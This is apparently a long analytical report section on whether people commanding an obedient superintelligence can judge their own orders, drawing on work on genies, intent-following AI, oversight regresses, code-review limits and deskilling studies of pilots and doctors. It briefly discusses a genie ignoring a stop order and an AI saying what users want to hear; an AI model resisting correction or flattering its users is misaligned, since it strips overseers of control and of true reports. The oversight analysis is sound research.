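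Commanders could also still use track records, which Goldman thinks may be a novice's best evidence. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Likewise, people who know nothing about air conditioning can tell that a repairer got it working again. The superintelligence would soon have an excellent record of this kind.

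But that record would mostly confirm what the scenario already assumes, that the servant is competent and honest. The commander has to judge whether the order itself was good. Some of a thousand perfectly executed orders could still have been foolish, and the perfect execution might even make them look wise. The commander needs to know what to ask for, which is a different problem from that of Goldman's novice, who needs to know whom to believe.

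The eclipse example suggests that ignorant commanders could judge their own orders after the event if the effects eventually become obvious to everybody, as the price of electricity does. They could not judge a small risk of a large accident this way, and they might notice a falling water table only when the wells ran dry. Even an obvious result can be hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Goldman points out that novices can see a treated system recover faster than untreated ones, but if the servant manages every river on the continent according to the same order, no unmanaged rivers are left for comparison.

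### Patients, clients and ministers

People already give instructions about work they could not do themselves, often with good results. A woman with a worn-out hip cannot replace the joint or assess the surgeon's technique. She can still decide sensibly whether to have the operation once she understands how much better she is likely to walk, what might go wrong and how long she would be off work. This example is consistent with premise (1), because she does need to understand something. But she needs to understand the consequences of the surgery rather than how to perform it, and a doctor can explain the consequences in an afternoon. She is also a user in Plato's sense, because she will be walking on the new hip.

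She is less able to judge preventive medicine. If she takes tablets for high blood pressure for twenty years and never has a stroke, she cannot tell whether the tablets prevented one. She has to rely on clinical trials, drug regulators and the option of a second opinion. Patients manage as well as they do partly because other people check what they cannot. The commanders would have only the servant's checks, which would be accurate but would not test whether the commanders had asked for the right thing.

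Clients of architects show a different weakness. Their typical mistakes concern matters on which they are the authority, not technical ones such as the load on a beam, which an engineer calculates for them. A client approves the drawings, moves in and finds that the kitchen is dark at breakfast. The drawings were accurate and showed which way the windows faced, but he didn't know how to use that information to picture living there. He would probably do better with his second house. Commanders who had only ever known one way of running a society would be like a client who has only ever lived in one house.

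Civilian ministers who give orders to generals are probably the best comparison for a superintelligence's commanders, because they make large, irreversible decisions that mostly affect other people. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), a guide from Australia's parliamentary library, describes policymakers as increasingly dependent on expert advice, partly because it gives their decisions authority. Yet many democracies deliberately put soldiers under civilians who may never have served, on the theory that the purpose of a war is not a military question.

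In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly argue that people can responsibly use military AI whose inner workings they cannot follow, provided that they have good practical judgement and "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the system does. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets but miss the reasons for sparing them. Commanders could meet the modest knowledge requirement more easily than the requirement for judgement, which Wood and Rebera think comes from good character, well-trained intuitions and experience. They have in mind soldiers who train for it.

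Some of the most successful civilian war leaders studied war closely. In *Supreme Command* (2002), the historian Eliot Cohen argues that Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion succeeded partly because they questioned their generals relentlessly. Lincoln borrowed books on strategy from the Library of Congress. In 1947 Ben-Gurion spent weeks interrogating the officers of the Haganah, the Jewish underground army, about what it could and could not do. Neither man could have done a general's job, so being able to do the work does not seem necessary for judging it. But Cohen chose four leaders who won, so we cannot tell from his cases how often a confident civilian has asked the wrong questions and made things worse. His leaders also had generals who disagreed with one another. An outsider can easily learn a plan's weak points by hearing two professionals argue about it, and the commanders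 of an obedient superintelligence would not have that opportunity.

Premise (1) therefore seems true, but the understanding it requires seems much less than a practitioner's. A person who could not do the work can judge an order if the results affect them directly or if they have studied the subject hard enough to ask good questions. It is still unclear whether even this lesser understanding depends on somebody doing the work.

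### Organisations that buy work they no longer do

Organisations that contract out work offer some evidence on that point. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lets nuclear site operators use contractors but requires each operator to remain an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the capability to understand where and when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and review and accept the result. In terms of the five abilities, operators may give up much of the doing but must still be able to specify and check the work.

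ONR cites a rule of the western European regulators that an operator must always have staff of its own who understand the plant's design and how it actually operates. ONR also expects operators to have a strategy for acquiring expert design knowledge from the firm that sold them the plant. The people with this knowledge need not be on the payroll, and contractors trained in the operator's own procedures can fill the role, but the regulator wants the organisation giving the orders to understand its orders. *The "Intelligent Customer"*, by the specialist website Human Factors 101, warns that an organisation that loses this capability may no longer understand its own safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe to run.

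A rule is only evidence of what regulators believe. ONR supports this one with a list of events to which decisions about contractors directly contributed. They include the construction of the reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, which both started up more than a decade late. Also on the list are the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. All of these had several causes, and a list of failures doesn't show how many poorly informed customers avoided failure.

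Human Factors 101 also mentions a more specific example, the loss of an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the contractor's safety case for the aircraft left many hazards unresolved and that the Ministry of Defence accepted it anyway. Because the Nimrod had flown for thirty years, people assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. They made the same mistake as a commander who takes ten quiet years as proof that the reactors are safe. An honest servant would have pointed out the unresolved hazards, which might well have saved the aircraft, but it could not have made the Ministry read the safety case carefully.

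In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington extend the argument to whole governments. They argue that officials learn by doing, so a government that hands its work to consultancies gradually stops learning. It then becomes less able to tell what it needs or whether the advice it has bought is any good, so it buys more. Lord Agnew, then a Cabinet Office minister, made a similar complaint in a leaked 2020 letter. He wrote that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving its most able people of the hardest problems.

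The book's evidence doesn't fully support its thesis. It relies heavily on case studies of projects that went badly, but governments have also mismanaged plenty of projects with their own staff. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a ministry may hire consultants after budget cuts have already removed its experts. Much of the book's case also concerns the consultancies' incentives, since a firm that advises a government on what to buy may profit from the answer, and the servant has no such incentives. The claim that officials who never run anything forget how to ask good questions does apply, but a failed project is poor evidence for it unless one knows how well the same officials would have judged with more practice.

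These organisations can get the understanding they need by hiring people who have done the work elsewhere, an advantage the commanders would not have. A nuclear operator that needs an intelligent customer can hire an engineer who has spent twenty years building reactors for somebody else, and a government that regrets its outsourcing can recruit from the firms it hired. Once a superintelligence does all the engineering, nobody will have done the work, and commanders who want human advisers of this kind will have to train them from scratch.

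## Whether the servant's advice can replace the commander's judgement

The best objection to this worry is that commanders who cannot hire an experienced engineer can still ask the servant. The servant knows more about dams than any engineer, has no department to protect, and answers every question truthfully at any hour. Philip II of Spain, by contrast, governed his empire using letters that took months to cross an ocean, from officials who often had reasons to distort the truth. An ignorant commander with an honest superintelligence might be better informed than any ruler in history. Premise (2), that the servant's advice cannot fully replace the commander's own understanding, would then be false, or true only in ways too small to matter.

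Suppose a commander who has never looked after an old person orders the servant to end loneliness among the old. The servant can work out what he means, show him what would happen, explain it in terms he can follow, and consult him before it acts.

### What an ignorant commander gets

King Midas had nobody to work out what he meant. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why wishes like his go wrong. Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building, but the device doesn't understand English, so he specifies that she should get as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He can keep adding exceptions,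 but he also cares about her health, her state of mind and the family dog, and he can't know in advance which of these a plan will threaten. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality".

In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky explained that this point is about how much an AI would have to be made to want, and doesn't imply that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. Because the servant follows intent, a commander who orders it to end loneliness doesn't have to forbid it to kill lonely people. The servant reads thousands of sensible exceptions into a one-line order, more reliably than any civil service ever has.

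Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "genie" for a system that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A "genie-with-a-preview" would first predict the salient results of a command and ask for confirmation. Bostrom doubts that a commander could rely on an undo button, because a genie that had made the last command its final goal would ignore an order to stop. The obedient servant in this report would always stop, so its commander could preview a plan, try it in one town and cancel it if he disliked the result.

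The preview for the loneliness order might describe a programme of companion machines that would, within ten years, cut the share of old people who say they are often lonely from 30% to 4%. Their children would also visit half as often, and the servant could add that the commander would probably come to regret this. Few ministers have had a forecast that useful. If the commander didn't understand it, the servant could explain it using the commander's own grandmother as an example, and answer as many follow-up questions as he had.

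In 2024 the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd argued for building AI that follows instructions instead of pursuing human values as a whole. Consultation before acting is central to his case. He calls the aim "do what I mean and check" and models it on a good employee. If the boss wants higher sales of one product, the employee does not get them by taking sales from another. If the boss wants a European division, the employee brings back plans before committing to any, because each would close off different opportunities. The main attraction for Herd is that people don't have to decide now what the far future should be like, and can work it out as they go with an increasingly capable adviser. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* also lists as an advantage that such a system can query its user before and during a task, provided that it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. A superintelligence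 that knew its commander well would seldom fail to notice an ambiguity.

All this would prevent many orders that are bad only because the commander did not know something. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government ordered the Chinese population to kill sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also eat insects, and with fewer sparrows, insects damaged the crops. An honest servant could have warned of this, but some Chinese biologists did object, and the campaign went ahead anyway.

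### Asking, and wanting to know

A commander who does not know what to ask the servant seems able to fix this with a single instruction. Someone who has never thought about birds will not ask what sparrows eat, but he can ask what a thoughtful person would want to know before giving the order. He could also tell the servant to volunteer anything he would regret not knowing, and leave that instruction in force for his successors. Barak's definition requires the servant only to answer questions, but an obedient servant will also volunteer information when told to.

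Someone who doesn't want the answers is harder to help. In a comment on Herd's essay, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wrote that he suspects there is something like a "conservation law" for wisdom and folly, so that telling an AI to be truthful will not create wisdom in people who lack it. He was thinking of questions whose answers don't soon become clear, such as which politician to elect, and of advice that would be annoying to follow or make the person look foolish. Part of his worry is that an AI might say what its user wants to hear and even believe it. The scenario rules that out, but a commander could still cancel the instruction to volunteer bad news, or leave it in force and stop reading.

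Herd replied that the people controlling such a system would be among the smarter people, and at least not the most impulsive and foolish, though he did not know whether that would be good enough. This is a reasonable hope for the first commanders, who would have had to build the system or take charge of it. But the fifth generation might simply inherit the position, and then nothing would have selected them for wanting to hear the truth.

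Byrnes's worry is about character, and plenty of knowledgeable rulers have ignored good advice. That worry supports premise (2) only if understanding helps such people in a way that advice cannot. It probably does, because what a person already knows can come to mind whether he wants it to or not, while an ignorant commander has to be willing to listen first. A farmer who ordered the sparrows killed would have thought of the caterpillars they eat.

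### Short explanations

Even if the commander is willing to listen, any preview of his order's effects that is short enough for him to read leaves out nearly everything. If the order affects ten million old people, a preview with one twelve-word sentence about each would run to 120 million words, which would take him 1,000 days to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, is sceptical about previews. The future contains more detail than a brain can hold or a short conversation can cover, so a genie has to direct its user's attention to the details that matter. It can do this when it suspects that a feature of the plan might bother the user but isn't sure. If it is wrong about the user's values and doesn't know how, it will not know which details to mention. The servant would rarely be wrong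 about values its commander already has, so if he would mind the fall in family visits, it would put that at the top of the page.

Even an honest adviser also has to choose how to word a summary, and that choice can change the commander's decision. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues published an experiment in which patients, doctors and business students chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of every 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and 34 were alive after five years. All 100 survived the radiation treatment, but only 22 were alive after five years. Among participants who saw these results as numbers of survivors, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw them as numbers of deaths.

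This is weaker evidence for premise (2) than it first appears, because the wording swayed the doctors and the patients about equally. The doctors' medical training did not protect them, so understanding social care might not protect a commander either. The servant could also present a choice in both wordings and point out when the commander's answer changed, which human advisers seldom do.

Some of the servant's reasons might be impossible to summarise in a way the commander could understand. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people lack access to it. For example, some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its workings are opaque because the developer claims them as a trade secret. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people could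 not follow it even with full access. Rost expects a superintelligence in government to be incomprehensible, since its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot.

But Rost is discussing a superintelligence that holds authority over citizens, who are entitled to reasons they can assess. A commander, like the hip patient, can ignore the calculations as long as he understands what the result would be like. Incomprehensibility would be a bigger problem if the result itself were hard to describe, as with a gradual change in how people become attached to one another that nobody yet had a word for.

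### Advice about the advice

A cautious commander might ask how far he should rely on the forecast, but only the servant that made it could tell him. Consulting a second copy of the servant would add nothing because, as Goldman argues, experts who merely repeat each other provide no additional evidence.

Rost compares oversight of a superintelligence with oversight of a central bank. Legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but they can read the bank's minutes, compare inflation with its target, question its officials with help from their own economists, and appoint somebody else. If one of these checks is weak, the others may be strong. Rost argues that under a superintelligence the checks would fail together, because they all depend on people who can evaluate its performance for themselves. Judging it by results leads to a regress, because people need a measure of success,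 and they may need the very ability they lack to tell whether that measure captures what they care about.

This would be a very serious problem for real commanders, who would have no guarantee that their AI was honest. It does much less harm in the scenario because the servant is reliable. A commander who believes the servant ends up with true beliefs even if he can't prove that he should believe it, just as a child can learn where Peru is by trusting an accurate atlas.

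The regress about measures is harder to dismiss, because it partly concerns values. Suppose an old woman talks to her companion machine all day, has stopped missing her son, and says she is not lonely. The servant can report this truthfully, along with her health and her son's opinion. Whether this is what the commander wanted depends on his values, and he may never have considered a case like hers.

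### When there is little intent to interpret

A person can want something definite without having considered it. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable to save the mother if that meant losing the dog, a convicted murderer's life, or every copy of a Bach fugue. Few readers have thought about this before, but most will find that they have reactions, which a superintelligence could predict. Following intent works because people's morality already partly answers questions that nobody has asked them. Yudkowsky calls wishes "leaky generalizations" of that morality, and the servant can use the rest of it to work out what a wish leaves out.

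The servant has less to guide its interpretation of a wish when the commander has few moral views behind it. A commander who has sat with a dying parent probably has feelings about companion machines that the servant can take into account. One who grew up among such machines may think they are obviously fine, in which case providing them is a good order by his own standards. Or he may have no view at all, and then the servant has no intent to discover. It can ask him, but people often produce an opinion just because someone asks for one. When George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati in 1978 about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", about a third gave an opinion.

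This is the best of the replies. The servant can supply any number of facts, but facts alone do not give a commander a view about what matters. If Rousse is right that caring about things takes practice, later commanders might often lack such a view.

An honest servant could still help the commander. It could tell him what earlier generations thought about growing old, or arrange for him to spend a month with people who live without the machines. Both would educate him, so they would restore his judgement rather than replace it. The servant could also prefer reversible plans until he had made up his mind, but that could go on indefinitely, and at some point somebody has to decide that his view is settled enough to act on.

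### The dilemma of latitude

Commanders must also decide how much of each order to leave to the servant. Suppose a commander leaves very little, and orders a particular model of companion machine for everyone over seventy. The servant warns him about the effect on family visits, but he insists, and by spring there are ten million machines. The servant has used its intelligence to improve the machines, but the order is still the one he first gave.

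Suppose the commander tells the servant to do whatever is best for old people. The result will probably be better, but the servant has had to decide what "best" means, and the commander has contributed little except the topic. If he gives the servant little latitude, it carries out his bad orders as given, but if he gives it a great deal, it in effect makes the decisions and he only agrees to them.

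Bostrom similarly argues that a sovereign could behave like a genie if its goal were to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given a genie. A superintelligent genie could predict its next command, so it is not obvious what anybody gains by making it wait. Yudkowsky argues that the only safe genie is one that shares all its user's standards of judgement, and that with such a genie "wishing is superfluous". Both are discussing how to make an AI safe, but their arguments also imply that commanders' orders add less as the servant gets better at working out what they mean.

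Commanders might gradually come to simply approve a superintelligence's advice, without ever deciding to. Rost expects that if legislatures see a superintelligence do well in one domain, they will give it others, one after another. Each transfer would be lawful and sensible, but together they would leave the legislatures with little to do.

If commanders lost the ability to judge their own orders, the people they govern might not be worse off. A commander who knows how little he understands, and leaves nearly everything to a servant that shares his aims, would give few foolish orders. If the worry is only about harm from bad orders, this nearly answers it. But the servant's judgement would then have replaced his, and he would be in command only in the sense that he could still refuse its advice.

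A veto is worth having only if the commander can use it well. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 plans the servant proposes are bad by the commander's own standards, because it had to guess at views he hasn't formed. If he vetoes 5% of all plans but can't tell which are bad, he stops, on average, one bad plan and 49 good ones. He would do better never to use his veto unless a bad plan does more than 49 times as much harm as a good one does good.

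American courts have faced a mild version of this problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they received written warnings about its limitations and it did not determine the sentence. Rost thinks the program can remain an adviser there because a judge can still form an independent view of the defendant. Later research also found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers given very little information, so judges had no great reason to defer to it. A judge whose program was nearly always right would find it much harder to justify departing from its advice.

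Herd's employee avoids both extremes by taking some latitude and checking in often, but it is hard to decide how often. Grace says that checking in once a day might be a small burden, but that things could get very slow if a person had to understand every decision. Suppose the servant makes ten million choices a day while carrying out standing orders, and the commander can think properly about 20. The servant has to pick one choice in 500,000 to show him. To pick well, it needs to know what matters to him, and he can't check the selection without looking at what it left out.

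### Checking a few decisions

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes a way for people to stay in charge of work they can no longer inspect. The proposal concerns programming projects in which AI agents change the code faster than the responsible engineers can read it. The engineers would approve written decisions and contracts instead of trying to read every change. The decisions record what the project has chosen and why, and the contracts specify what each part of the program must provide to the others. Automatic checks would then compare every change with these records, which are short, stable and far fewer than the changes.

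A simple model in the paper shows why reading cannot keep up. Let agents make *r* changes a day, each of which relies on *k* pieces of recorded knowledge, and let each piece be out of date with probability *s*. People can read *c* changes a day, and when they read one that relies on something out of date, they notice with probability *d*. Once *r* exceeds *c*, the number of such changes that escape notice each day is

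(*r* − *cd*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*].

Suppose reviewers can read 100 changes a day, and take Gholinejad's illustrative values of *k* = 5, *s* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.8. If agents make 100 changes a day, about 4.5 changes based on out-of-date knowledge escape review each day. If they make 1,000, about 208 do. Fresher records that lowered *s* to 0.01 would reduce the 208 to about 45, while faster agents would make the problem worse. These figures are not measurements, and many of the changes that escape would be harmless, since knowledge can be out of date in this sense and still be true.

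Commanders could approve perhaps a hundred standing orders and have the servant check everything it did against them. A person can study a hundred orders, and a legislature that passes general laws already works somewhat like this. The servant would check its actions without error, so the commanders would only have to keep the orders right.

That last task still requires judgement. In one of Gholinejad's invented examples, a project's team decides not to store copies of a price and records why. Months later, an agent adds such a store to make the program faster. The check detects the conflict, and the project's owners have to decide whether the old reason still applies. The servant could tell commanders everything relevant about an inherited order, including whether its factual basis had changed, but the commanders would still have to decide whether its purpose justified its drawbacks. Each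 mistake would also matter more, because every standing order governs a great many actions.

Gholinejad labels the claims for this method as opinion and reports no measured effect. The paper includes a survey of 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 220 of them had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that named locations within the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations could not be found, depending on how one counts. This is weak evidence that written instructions decay with time, because a missing location does not necessarily make an instruction wrong, and files that had gone longer without an update did not have more missing locations. A better warning is that the developer of Gholinejad's own tool never used its decision records while building it, and stopped logging lessons 33 days before the last change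 to the code. One programmer's habits prove little, but commanders would have to keep up their reviews for generations.

### Removing the commander

If the commander's judgement is the weak point, an AI could do without it. Yudkowsky has also proposed that a superintelligence carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where it could predict these wishes with some confidence and they broadly agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to impose it. On the loneliness question, it would estimate what people, including the old, would want after as much thought as they needed, and no official would have to form a view.

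Bostrom thinks that people with opposed beliefs, such as a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist, might both accept the proposal, since each expects a better-informed humanity to adopt his views. The proposal also leaves room for moral progress, unlike a fixed list of instructions.

The proposal does away with commanders, so nobody would need to be competent to command. This might not be permanent, though. Bostrom notes that humanity's idealised wish could be for a democratic world government, or for an AI that prevents catastrophes and otherwise leaves people to fend for themselves. People would then be giving orders again, and their ability to judge those orders would matter again.

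Much would depend on when the AI extrapolated people's wishes. If it did so once, starting from the adults alive at the time, the ignorance of later generations would not affect the answer, but they would live with conclusions drawn from other people's starting points. If it started afresh with each generation, it would increasingly be working with people who had few convictions. What someone would wish for if they knew more might depend on the order in which they learned things and the experiences they had along the way. The range of possible wishes would presumably be wider for a person with few settled views. Requiring people's extrapolated wishes to agree would stop the AI from acting on an arbitrary answer, but it would leave many questions open. Bostrom also warns that an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds.

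Nobody could easily check the result either. Idealised wishes are supposed to differ from present ones, so a person appalled by a preview of them might have found an error or might only be showing his own ignorance. Deciding which is true takes the kind of judgement the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

A commander could order an obedient servant to do what he would order if he understood the matter fully. This would give the servant almost unlimited latitude, and it might be the best order available to an ignorant commander. He would have to know himself well enough to give it. His successors could cancel it at any time, so they would have to leave it in force even when they disliked the results.

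## What happens to skill when a machine does the work

So far the commander's ignorance has been an assumption. According to premise (3), it would arise because people who neither do nor study a kind of work lose their understanding of it, or never gain any. Researchers have tested versions of this claim on pilots, doctors, school pupils and programmers. Their results help to distinguish four problems. A skill may decay for lack of practice, or a person may never learn it. Someone who still has the skill may stop paying attention because they rarely have to step in. In each of these cases, the person may also fail to notice what has happened.

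### The operator who only watches

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator stands by. Designers automate what they can, often because they consider the operator unreliable, and leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. A failing plant behaves strangely, so taking over requires more skill than running the plant normally did, but the operator has had less practice.

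Bainbridge, a psychologist, gave several reasons to expect the operator to do badly. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a rusty one overshoots and then can't tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from his own correction. Operators also recall knowledge less readily when they seldom use it. She thought that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so they retain little from classroom lessons without practical exercises. Finally, an operator needs a sense of what the plant is doing, which people who controlled plants by hand got by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before taking over.

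Watching a reliable machine is also hard. Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot usefully watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a similar problem with today's AI agents, which ask for approval so often that their users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

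Much of this does not apply to commanders, who never have to take over because the superintelligence never fails. Bainbridge's point about supervision is more relevant. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable, which she called "an impossible task". A commander has a better chance than her operator because he only has to decide whether he wants a dam, not check its design. But if Bainbridge is right about practice, he will not learn much about what a dam involves from explanations alone.

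She had a related worry about well-designed displays. Research on memory suggested that people remember material better when they had to work out what it means, so she speculated, and said she was speculating, that an operator who takes in information without effort might learn little about the plant. If she was right, the servant's explanations could be good enough for each decision and still leave the commander no better prepared for the next one.

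### What pilots forget

Aviation provides the best evidence on which skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

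Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots who fly constantly, but with automation, show the same pattern. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. In one condition the pilots flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot which way to steer. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this to keep their skills sharp. Most still flew well. While approaching the airport area, they strayed from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 when the autopilot was flying, and from an assigned course in 1 of 48 cases, compared with none. Neither difference was statistically significant.

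The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers took away the navigation computer, so the pilots had to navigate with charts and radio beacons. All had trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where a pilot who cannot land must climb away, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. Nearly everyone could still operate the beacon equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

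The researchers also disabled the cockpit's warning system, without telling the pilots, and introduced faults in the instruments. The pilots almost always said that something was wrong, but when a single altimeter or heading indicator was faulty, about a third of them did not check it against the others. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off.

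Inattention may explain some of this. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the navigation computer on and 5% with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the pilots who daydreamed more may also have been worse navigators to begin with.

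The study had no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand, and nobody had tested these 16 earlier in their careers. The gap between handling and thinking may partly reflect harder thinking tasks, since the researchers deliberately chose an airport most of the pilots didn't know. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faults than those who didn't, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures. The study's main result is more credible because it agrees with the 1971 experiment, which did test the same people before and after.

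If the pattern is general, commanders could lose some of the skills they need to judge their orders. The pilots lost some of their ability to keep track of a situation, check one source against another and work out what follows. A commander needs these abilities to foresee side effects and check results. The pilots did keep their handling skill, but that is the one a commander can most easily do without, because the superintelligence does all the handling.

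Other kinds of knowledge last much longer. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick published tests of 733 people who had studied Spanish at school or college up to fifty years earlier. Most had hardly used it since. They forgot a good deal in the first few years, but what they still knew after that barely declined for about 25 years, and those who had studied more kept more. A broad understanding of how hospitals or rivers work may last more like a language than like the steps of a landing procedure. If so, the first commanders, who had spent decades acquiring theirs, might keep enough of it to judge their orders for the rest of their lives.

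### A fall in detection

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was used, so the doctors still did some procedures without it. The study compares procedures done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

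The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the study wasn't randomized, and patients in the two periods may have differed in how many adenomas they had.

The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8% of those under 60. For age alone to explain the 6-point fall in detection, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, which is unlikely given such a small change in the median. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so that change should have raised detection. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still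 found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower.

Workload is a more serious objection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. These people may have differed from earlier patients in ways that nobody recorded, and busier doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths.

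Another of the study's figures raises doubts. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without any AI a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. It could have arisen because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors were inattentive. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and that the number of advanced adenomas did not change.

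The closest thing to a replication suggests the opposite. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at a Japanese centre through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in procedures without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. This is reassuring about periods longer than three months, but the doctors were also gaining experience, which could hide a small loss of skill.

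A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), highlights a different result. Doctors found large adenomas and cancers more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. This study was not randomised either, so the patients in the rooms without AI may have been sicker, although the two groups were well matched on the characteristics the researchers compared.

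Even if the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate was real, it probably wasn't a loss of skill in the ordinary sense. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, had 27.6 years of experience on average, and went on working without AI on some days throughout the three months. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the software was off. Lost attention might return once a doctor had a reason to concentrate, whereas lost skill has to be relearned. Commanders would find it especially hard to stay attentive, because a superintelligence that never makes mistakes would give them few reasons to concentrate.

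### Never learning the skill

Pilots and doctors learned their work before the machines arrived. Anyone born under an obedient superintelligence would begin learning with the machine already there, so its effect on beginners is more relevant to them. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both deskilling and never-skilling from "mis-skilling", in which a trainee acquires a flawed ability that looks like genuine learning. Mis-skilling is less of a danger if the superintelligence is honest, because what it taught would be true.

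Deskilling is easier to reverse than never-skilling. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments in the 1880s that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. A minister who has not thought about hospitals for twenty years could probably recover much of what she knew within a few months. Her grandson, who never learned any of it, would have to start from the beginning and might not know which subjects to study first.

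Researchers can randomise beginners, so the experiments on learning are better designed than the studies of experts. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help. One group of classes practised with only their books and notes. A second group had a chatbot based on GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, and a third had the same model set up as a tutor. The tutor had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

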